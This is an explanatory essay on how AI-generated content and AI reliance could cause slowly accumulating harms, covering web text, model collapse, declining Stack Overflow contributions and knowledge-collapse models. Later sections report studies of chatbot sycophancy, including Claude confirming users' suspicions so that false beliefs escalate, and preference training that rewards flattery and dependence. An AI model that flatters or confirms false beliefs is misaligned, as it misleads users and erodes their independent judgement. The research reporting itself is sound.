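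Text has no filter as strong as this. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*. The share was about 6% on government and university sites.

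Their figures allow a rough estimate of what a reader would see if she followed web links at random. She would spend about 30% of her time in the most-linked group, which has only about 4% of the pages. Between 16% and 21% of the pages she saw would contain AI text, compared with 24% of all pages. That is a much smaller reduction than in music. However, real people don't follow links at random, and the archive leaves out most social media, so nobody yet knows what share of the text people read comes from AI.

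Search tools built on AI might be expected to avoid such pages, but they don't avoid them consistently. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of them and checked the sources they cited. About 16% of the sources were AI-generated, with large differences between tools:

| Tool | AI-generated share of cited sources |
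|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The detector raised no false alarms on 200 human texts. It missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI text, assuming that AI wrote all of them. If it missed as much elsewhere, the true share of cited sources that are AI-generated would be about 23%, close to the share for the web as a whole. Differences between tools suggest that developers could reduce this share. The 25 most-cited sites, many of them government sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied 3% of the AI-generated sources.

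Google's summaries may favour AI text. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of searches on subjects such as health and money. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the auditors allowed for each document's ranking.

The summaries are also AI-generated text, and a small number of them can reach many people because Google puts them above the other results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one on 13.7% of 55,393 searches, and on 64.7% of those that were questions. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of US adults said they ever read them. People clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that showed one, according to another study that *User First Intelligence* cites. For most readers the summary is therefore the last thing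 they see on the subject, so one faulty summary of a popular question could mislead many people.

The websites that supplied the facts lose those visits. Mitra and colleagues call this the paradox of reuse, because a search service that answers from other people's pages weakens the reason to write them. Xu and colleagues found that well over half of the pages cited in Google's summaries carry display advertising. The publishers of those pages earn less when nobody clicks through. Whether people then contribute less is a separate question.

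### The cost of sorting good from bad

An AI-generated song that nobody plays has no effect on listeners, but an editor who rejects an AI-generated story has still read it. For people who sort submissions, exposure to AI-generated material therefore depends on how much is submitted, even if none of it is published.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents and found a type of harm that earlier lists had missed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", and it happens when AI-generated material fills a space meant for human work, such as a portal for job applications or creative writing. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online portals, so writers who had never used AI could no longer submit stories through them. Most incidents in the study similarly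 harmed people who had not used the AI system involved.

This harm can accumulate in the strict sense. Suppose an editor can read 50 submissions a day. If 60 arrive each day, ten are left over, and after 30 days she has 300 unread. Unread submissions stay in the pile, so the carry-over is 1. There is also a threshold, because the backlog starts to grow only when more than 50 arrive in a day. She can stop it by closing the portal, hiring help or reading less carefully, but each has drawbacks, and reading less carefully lets worse material through.

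Software maintainers have the same problem with security reports, because they can't safely ignore any of them. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that a great many devices use to transfer data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Later that year, though, he described how a researcher using AI tools had found dozens of genuine bugs in curl. AI tools can therefore add to maintainers' work or make it more productive, depending on whether the sender checks the output first.

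Editors could use detectors to reduce the number of submissions they have to read, but some honest authors would be wrongly flagged. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 45 entries in a contest with 1,000 human authors. The same company's commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so it would probably flag none of those entries. Even a good detector may not settle a dispute. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

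We don't know how common overload is. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues used databases that define an incident as a single event, and they note that harms which build up gradually rarely appear in them. Newspapers are also more likely to report that a magazine closed its portal than that an editor now works an extra hour each evening.

### Accuracy and trust

Whether AI answers make people worse informed depends on what they would have read otherwise. Xu and colleagues broke Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the source. The summaries did, however, cite more credible sites than those in the ordinary first-page results. A source's credibility was a poor predictor of whether the summary reported it faithfully, so better sources would not by themselves fix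 the errors.

Errors and omissions matter more in medicine. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit in which the vast majority of Google's summaries on pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards. A parent who used to read a hospital's whole page might now miss its warning about when to call a doctor, though one who used to rely on an anonymous forum might be better off with the summary.

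Experiments can make this comparison directly. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had people in the UK research political questions with either a chatbot or an ordinary search. The two methods were about equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

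People who know AI can fake anything may also stop believing what is true. Altay and Gilardi tested part of this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). They showed nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK a set of news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label made people think a headline was less accurate, even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

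Doubt can also lead people to better sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) reports an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. Some readers tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones and saw how hard it was. They came to trust news less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Perhaps readers value a reliable newspaper more when they find it harder to tell what is real.

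This is some evidence against premise 4 of the argument for slow harm, which says that nothing offsets the effects. The evidence is limited because these people already read a serious newspaper, and someone with no such source may believe less of everything. To find out, researchers would have to measure trust in true and false statements separately over several years, since a reader who had only become more careful would lose trust mainly in the false ones.

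### When models learn from other models

Researchers worry that training new models on text that older models wrote could cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before.

A simple case shows how variety can disappear. Suppose a program takes the heights of a sample of 100 adults from a large town, calculates their average and variance (the average squared distance from that average), and assumes that heights follow a bell curve. It then generates 100 new heights from that curve. A second program repeats the process using only those 100 generated heights, a third uses the second program's output, and so on.

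The average of a sample always sits slightly closer to the sample than the town's true average does, so the variance that the program measures is slightly too small. With n people, it is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After t rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people disappear first. At the start, 4.6% of people are more than two standard deviations from the average. With 37% of the variance left, only about 0.1% would be that far from it. The 37% is an average raised by a few runs that keep much more, and a typical run keeps about 13%. With a million people instead of 100, the expected loss after 100 rounds would be only 0.01%.

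In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed something similar in a small language model. They trained each version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

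Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally delete their old data. They proved that the error of a simple statistical model stays below a fixed limit if the original data and every later batch remain in the training set. Experiments with language and image models supported this.

The heights show why. If all the earlier people stay in the pool, the second batch makes up half of it, the third a third, and the k-th only 1/k. Random error in the k-th batch then reduces the expected variance by a factor of just 1 − 1/(nk²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so with n = 100 the total loss never exceeds about 1.6%:

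| Rounds | Variance left, newest batch only | Variance left, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Keeping the originals doesn't protect against every kind of error. In an early experiment, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, trained a small image model on about 1,000 photographs of flowers. They kept the photographs in the training set but doubled the set each round by adding generated images. By the fourth model, the photographs made up an eighth of the set, and the model could no longer produce a decent flower. Adding fewer generated images slowed the decline, and training for twice as long did not prevent it.

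In the heights example, adding data at this rate would barely reduce the variance. The flowers probably got worse because the model was poor, so every batch contained the model's mistakes as well as random error. The bell curve in the heights example is the right shape by assumption, and a real model never fits its data so well. Martínez and colleagues warn that their model and data were too small to generalise from.

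Later work has found that much depends on the definition of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) proves for simplified models that even if only one training example in a thousand is artificial, enlarging the training set can eventually stop improving performance, which is much milder than a model's output turning into nonsense. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions that developers can easily avoid.

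Experience since then supports them. Leading models kept improving through 2026, even as the AI share of the web grew faster than before. This rules out a collapse severe enough to outweigh everything else that developers did, but it doesn't show that AI text in the training data was harmless, because the models might have improved faster without it. Developers also choose their data, and can discard poor pages and keep archives from before 2022. Some AI-generated data helps, particularly if developers can check it, as they can with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests.

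Old archives can't help with events after 2022, or with subjects that people have written very little about. The heights example suggests that the risk is greatest for such subjects, because a sample of 100 loses variety 10,000 times as fast as a sample of a million. Languages with few speakers online may be especially exposed. Mitra and colleagues cite a study which found that text machine-translated into these languages tends to be of low quality, probably because people publish it to earn advertising money. A developer who wanted more text in one of these languages would have trouble avoiding such translations. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on non-English pages (17%) than on English ones, but they grouped all the other languages together, so their estimate can't show whether a small language has far more.

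## Sameness of ideas and the stock of human knowledge

If millions of users take suggestions from the same few chatbots, people's ideas could lose variety, as AI models' outputs do in model collapse. People who get private answers from a chatbot might also stop publishing questions and answers that others could use. No single user would notice either loss, because each still gets a good idea or a working answer.

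### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone. Of the rest, one group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and the other could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

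Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated how closely each story's list matched the average for the other stories in its group, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The unaided stories averaged 90.0. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, and each increase was about half a standard deviation.

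Whether sameness does harm depends on what the work is for. If a company asks 100 employees for product ideas and 30 submit the same good one, it has lost 29 chances to find something better. But 100 patients can get similar, clear letters about their test results without losing anything.

The effect also depends on how the AI is set up. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a modified version of the experiment in which the ideas came from AI with varied personas. The aided stories were no more alike than the unaided ones. The sample was only 97 stories, but the confidence intervals exclude increases in similarity as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the personas may not fully explain the result.

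In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied when the AI asked them questions. When it made suggestions instead, the range of ideas narrowed in one task but not in another, inventing products. Perhaps people inventing a product start from needs they have noticed themselves, and so copy the AI's suggestions less. Many real tasks involve several rounds of AI editing, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments rarely examined whether a person's contribution survives the later rounds.

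Sameness would accumulate only if it outlasted the use of AI or led people to use AI more. Doshi and Hauser's writers never wrote a second story without AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have gone on writing alike. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes a possible spiral, in which writers learn that readers prefer their AI-inspired stories, use AI more, and reduce variety further. But writers who had access to AI ideas did not rate their own stories more highly than other writers rated theirs, so the spiral would need feedback from readers. It would also run out of new users, since 88% of the writers who could ask for an AI idea in the experiment already did.

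Sameness can also spread through what people publish. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them by hand. An AI detector would not flag the article, although the model chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results narrow what gets published in the same way, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

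### A model in which rare knowledge disappears

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses a simulation to study how this narrowing could continue from one generation to the next.

1. A bell-shaped curve stands for everything there is to know about a subject, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.
2. In each round, people can pay full price for a piece of knowledge from anywhere on the curve, pay less for an AI version that comes only from the middle, or buy nothing.
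3. The 100 most recent pieces make up public knowledge.
4. People see how much each kind of source improved public knowledge in earlier rounds, and adjust their choices.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes the existing public knowledge for the whole truth. The AI then draws on the middle of a curve that is already narrower.

When the AI version was 20% cheaper, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when there was no discount. The fifth step makes the loss compound. Without new generations, the public still loses some rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep growing. Peterson adds that a "generation" could be one link in a chain of AI systems, such as an AI summary of an article that another AI wrote.

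In the simulation, rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, and people who notice this quickly help protect it by paying extra for it. An AI that covers a wider range also protects knowledge. In the main version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, cheap AI did very little damage. The simulation doesn't show which cut-off is closer to a real chatbot, and real users can also ask for unusual views.

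### Whether people contribute less

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where anybody with the same problem could find the solution years later. In the six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites, according to a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that Kallel and El Louadi (2026) discuss in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. In another study, the average fall was 14%.

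The result was different on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and technical support, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, compared with the same months a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. But the method can reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more, so the evidence against a small decline is weaker than against a large one.

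Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the analysis on 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release. The earlier dates showed that these posts had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop was not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. A similar earlier trend might explain part of the decline on Stack Overflow, although Ibrahim and Zaki did not analyse that site.

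By 2024–25, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24% relative to the hobby communities. That period is harder to interpret because Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results. AI-written posts explain only 2 to 3 percentage points of the rise. We know less about whether people or AI write the answers, since neither detector could reliably recognise comments from two of the four language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tried.

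Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. They used an AI system to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Because these are shares, the number of advanced questions also fell if the total number of questions dropped by more than about 72%.

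The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics. Many probably already had an answer on the site, so the public lost less knowledge than the fall in questions suggests. The loss of people may matter more. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that activity fell mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. If few newcomers join, the site could run short of experts later.

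Han and colleagues argue that AI is displacing the production of shared knowledge rather than online participation in general, because social sites such as Reddit have not declined in the same way. But the advice communities that Ibrahim and Zaki studied didn't decline either, even though they also produce practical knowledge.

There is less evidence about Wikipedia. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study, co-written by two of the three, which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. A general decline of Wikipedia would not easily explain a difference between subjects. But Ibrahim and Zaki describe the study's estimated effects on contributions as bounded.

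Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and companies' internal wikis. If so, the change is much less worrying for the people involved. But when someone fixes a bug in a private chat, a stranger with the same bug can't read the solution, though a later model might pass it on if the AI company trains on that chat.

### Why a shrinking stock is hard to notice

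Studies of websites measure how much people contribute each year, which can fall long before the total stock of knowledge does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a field has 100 units of useful knowledge. Each year 5% of it goes out of date and people add 5 units, so the stock stays at 100. Then contributions fall by 40%, to 3 units a year. Like lead in the body, the stock levels off where losses match additions, which is now at 60. After n years, the stock is

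60 + 40 × 0.95ⁿ

The last column of the table shows a field where knowledge goes out of date faster. Yearly contributions start at 20 units and also fall by 40%.

| Years after contributions fall | Stock if 5% goes out of date each year | Stock if 20% goes out of date each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 |
| 5 | 91 | 73 |
| 10 | 84 | 64 |
| 20 | 74 | 60 |
| In the end | 60 | 60 |

In the slower field, only 2 of the 40 units eventually lost are missing after a year, so an early measurement would understate the loss. The loss would appear sooner in a field such as programming, where tools change every few months.

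### How knowledge could collapse

In this example, contributions stay at 3 units a year no matter how small the stock gets. Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens if a smaller stock gives people less reason to contribute.

Their model covers decisions that require two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of her patient. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient, which helps her do her job. She also adds a little to what all doctors know, but she isn't rewarded for that. An AI system that advises her on her patient may improve the patient's care, but it gives her less reason to work through the case, so the profession learns less.

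General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. From one period to the next, it follows the equation

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here X measures how accurate the community's general knowledge is, E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes. If X is 1 and Σ² is 0.5, effort has to add 1 unit (λE = 1) to keep X at 1. If it adds only 0.6, X falls to 0.89. Doctors then understand less of what they learn about their patients, so they have less reason to learn it, and effort falls again.

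Whether the decline ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%.

To see why an elasticity of 4 is critical, suppose people make just enough effort to maintain a low level of knowledge, and that level then halves. Maintaining the new level takes only a quarter as much effort. If the elasticity is 2, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they make only an eighth as much, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

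When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge without causing a collapse. When it is above 4, a community with moderately accurate AI keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. If the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, the community loses all its general knowledge regardless of how much it had at first.

Better sharing makes collapse less likely because each person's effort then helps more people. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, adds that mandatory training, as in medicine, keeps people learning even when AI advice is good. The way AI pools knowledge may also matter. In a second model, presented in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, local or specialised AI systems improve learning in every setting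 considered, but replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in some respects.

People can also protect themselves by noticing when an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy an AI system instead of learning for themselves. Easy copying did not leave the population better off in the long run, because copied answers go out of date. The population did benefit when people whose copied answers had failed then learned for themselves.

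Acemoglu and colleagues show that the best policy in their model may be to suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers and then cap its accuracy permanently. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to make its product worse, and that a general cap would need international agreement. They prefer the model's other remedy, improving how people pool what they know.

The model's greatest weakness is that its conclusion depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect this elasticity to vary a lot, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model completely replaces the last, which leaves no older people to pass on what they know. The model also assumes that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge, but a patient can benefit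 from the right prescription without knowing any pharmacology, as long as the system that chose it is up to date.

The theory predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, because the AI depends on the same stock of knowledge. Researchers can test this prediction. The continued improvement of leading models is evidence against a collapse that is already far advanced, but not against a slow one, since the stock in the illustrative example was still at 91 after five years.

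### Answers that nobody can explain

A stock of knowledge can also grow while people understand less of it. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) is named for what builds up when we rely on answers before we can explain them. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain argues that machine learning extends this practice from drugs to many other subjects, because it finds patterns that predict well without a theory of why they do.

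Unexplained answers are dangerous because we can't predict when they will fail. Unexplained systems can also interact. Ten drugs form 45 pairs that could interact badly, and 100 drugs form 4,950. Zittrain describes two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices automatically. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged about 127% of the first's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, until a used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million. Zittrain also worries that companies will be satisfied with answers that work, and that public funding will draw academics away from finding the explanations.

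Intellectual debt accumulates easily because an answer stays unexplained until somebody does the research. But it isn't a harm in itself. Aspirin relieved pain for almost a century before anyone could explain how, and Zittrain accepts that such debts are often worth taking on. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that would record where institutions rely on unexplained systems and let academics examine the most important ones.

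O'Sullivan's *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (2026) extends the idea to expertise. Institutions used to take on intellectual debt deliberately and for narrow purposes, as when a hospital bought a system to predict which patients would get worse. Generative AI has made this debt routine in any work that involves writing. An essay or an analyst's report used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, and O'Sullivan asks what happens to a culture when writing no longer provides that evidence.

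This debt is of a different kind, because many people can explain what is in a student's essay even if the student can't, whereas nobody could explain how aspirin worked. An institution can resolve such a debt by asking an expert, as long as it still has one. The danger is greatest if experts retire and nobody has trained to replace them. O'Sullivan supports the argument with Kosmyna and colleagues' essay-writing experiment, which was too small and too short to show that this is happening.

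### When AI adds to the stock

AI now produces new knowledge too, which the simplest versions of these arguments leave out. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems in mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. In the illustrative example, AI would make up for the whole fall in human contributions if it added 2 units of knowledge a year, and would eventually raise the stock to 120 if it added 3.

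In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge without human help. The stock of knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, although more accurate AI advice still reduces it. They think AI is most likely to produce real novelty where a computer can check the result, as with games and formal proofs.

These theories therefore give the least cause for concern in mathematics. A correct proof doesn't go out of date, and once a computer has checked it, mathematicians can build on it without checking it again. It also leaves less intellectual debt than aspirin did, because it contains the reasons the theorem is true, even if people take years to understand them.

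But a theorem can't replace what people contributed to Stack Overflow, which was often a report of what happened when they tried something, such as installing a new version of a program. AI can supply some of this knowledge too, because an agent that runs code can find a bug and test a fix. The fix joins the shared stock only if somebody publishes it, and the company that paid for the agent's work may have no reason to. Kallel and El Louadi point out, though, that AI makes publishing easier, since it can turn a quick fix into documentation or a doctor's difficult case into a report. People could then spend less effort on each problem and still add more to public knowledge.

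Some knowledge has to start with a person, such as how a drug made a patient feel or which step of a form confused an applicant. People now type many such observations into chatbots instead of posting them in public. Whether anyone else learns from them depends largely on what AI companies do with the conversations, however capable the models become.

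## How separate effects could strengthen one another

A programmer who gets private answers from a chatbot may learn less and also post less in public. If the two losses are independent, the total harm is their sum. But if she returns to the chatbot because public answers are scarce, and learns even less as a result, each loss makes the other worse.

### Adding and compounding

Consider a loop with four links. Weaker skills let more errors through, the errors make public sources worse, worse sources make people rely more on AI, and heavier reliance weakens skills further. If each link passes on half of any change, a 10% worsening at one point causes a 5% worsening at the next. After a full trip round the loop, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the original change comes back, which is about 6%. A second trip brings back 6% of that, and so on. If g is the share that returns on each trip, the total is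 the original effect multiplied by

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

This is the same formula as for carry-over, but g measures how much of an effect comes back through other effects rather than how much of it lasts.

| Strength of each of the four links | Share that returns (g) | Total, if the original effect is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

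If g is below 1, the harm levels off. If g is 1 or above, the harm keeps growing until it reaches a limit, such as when people have no skill left to lose. Because g is the product of the strengths of the links, one very weak link keeps it small, and if a link is missing there is no loop. AI's effects could therefore strengthen each other and still add very little to the total harm.

### Which links have evidence behind them

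Weaker skills plausibly make errors harder to catch, because checking work often takes much of the skill needed to do it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. But the paper offers no measurement of whether such a loss leads people to miss more of the AI's mistakes. The software engineers who did worst on debugging questions after learning with AI are more direct evidence, but they had never acquired the skill, so their results don't show the effect of losing it.

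The next link, from uncaught errors to worse records and public sources, is also plausible. A good deal of AI-written text is already on the web, and search tools cite some of it. But AI text can be accurate, and some of its errors would have got past a skilled editor too. To show this link, researchers would have to find mistakes that got through because people had become worse at checking.

The idea that poorer sources make people rely more on AI is a conjecture. Somebody who keeps finding bad web pages may ask a chatbot instead, but she may equally turn to a source she trusts, as readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did after seeing how hard it was to recognise a fake photograph. In that case, bad sources would take people out of the feedback loop between poor sources and reliance on AI.

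Another conjecture is that people may invest less in training for a task they expect AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment." A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years has less reason to train junior lawyers now, and a student has less reason to study law. With fewer people learning the work, the firm then needs the AI more.

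This could happen even if the AI turned out worse than expected. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a firm that stopped training lawyers too early might have nobody to go back to. But a shortage of experts would also raise their pay and attract new ones. Kulveit and colleagues support the idea with reasoning rather than hiring figures. The damage could take decades to appear, since today's experts will keep working for years.

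Experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's flattery can make talking to other people about a problem seem harder and less necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked about discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). If they then stopped consulting friends, they would lose a check on the chatbot's flattery. This second step remains a conjecture, because people in the three-week trial spent as much time with others as before.

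Single conversations show signs of an actual loop. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Most of the conversations flagged for false beliefs escalated. Typically, a user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Most of the conversations in which users handed over judgements or decisions did not escalate.

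Even the most common type of severe case, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues also write that such episodes compound over a person's life, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in situations that reflect it. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't observe whether this happens.

### What short-term ratings reward

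Denton and colleagues argue that the way companies train chatbots could strengthen several of these links. Usually, people rate answers or choose between two. A second system, called a preference model, learns to predict which answers people will like, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A rating given a minute after an answer can reflect whether the code worked or the reply felt kind, but not whether the user will be able to write code alone next year.

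They call this "alignment myopia", alignment being the work of making AI behave as people want. A popular answer can still be good for people, as when a clear explanation both pleases a student and teaches her something. The argument applies when people prefer an answer that is worse for them, such as when the student would rather have the finished essay.

There is fairly good evidence that when people ask for personal advice, how much they like an answer can differ from how much it helps them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although the answers made them less willing to repair a conflict. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt that a sycophantic chatbot gave them more emotional support than a neutral one, but no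 more useful information.

Ratings from ordinary use also support this. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations flagged as potentially harmful. However, ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and often regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. They were still above average when users had come to accept a false belief. Ratings can therefore discourage a harm only if users notice it in time.

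Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. The model sometimes favoured such answers.

These findings support the argument about beliefs and personal decisions better than the one about competence, because none of the studies tested people's skills. The people who rated Claude chose to do so, and they might have rated a more cautious answer just as highly. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

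Some companies train models on written principles as well as ratings, but Denton and colleagues reply that these methods still mostly judge one answer at a time. They also say that training is only one cause of the harms they describe. A student under pressure to finish her homework would want a quick answer from any chatbot.

Social media companies faced a similar problem when they found that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, and many switched to measuring whether people kept coming back. But people also keep coming back to things they depend on, so a chatbot company that copied this approach could end up rewarding dependence directly. If it measured competence instead, somebody would have to decide when a user who asks for finished code should get a lesson.

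### From small harms to catastrophe

Some philosophers and AI researchers extend the idea of compounding to whole societies. They are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system quickly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many AI systems each do limited damage to different parts of society. In the accumulative case, the damage spreads from one part to another, for instance from financial markets to governments, and each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

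Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked material has ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

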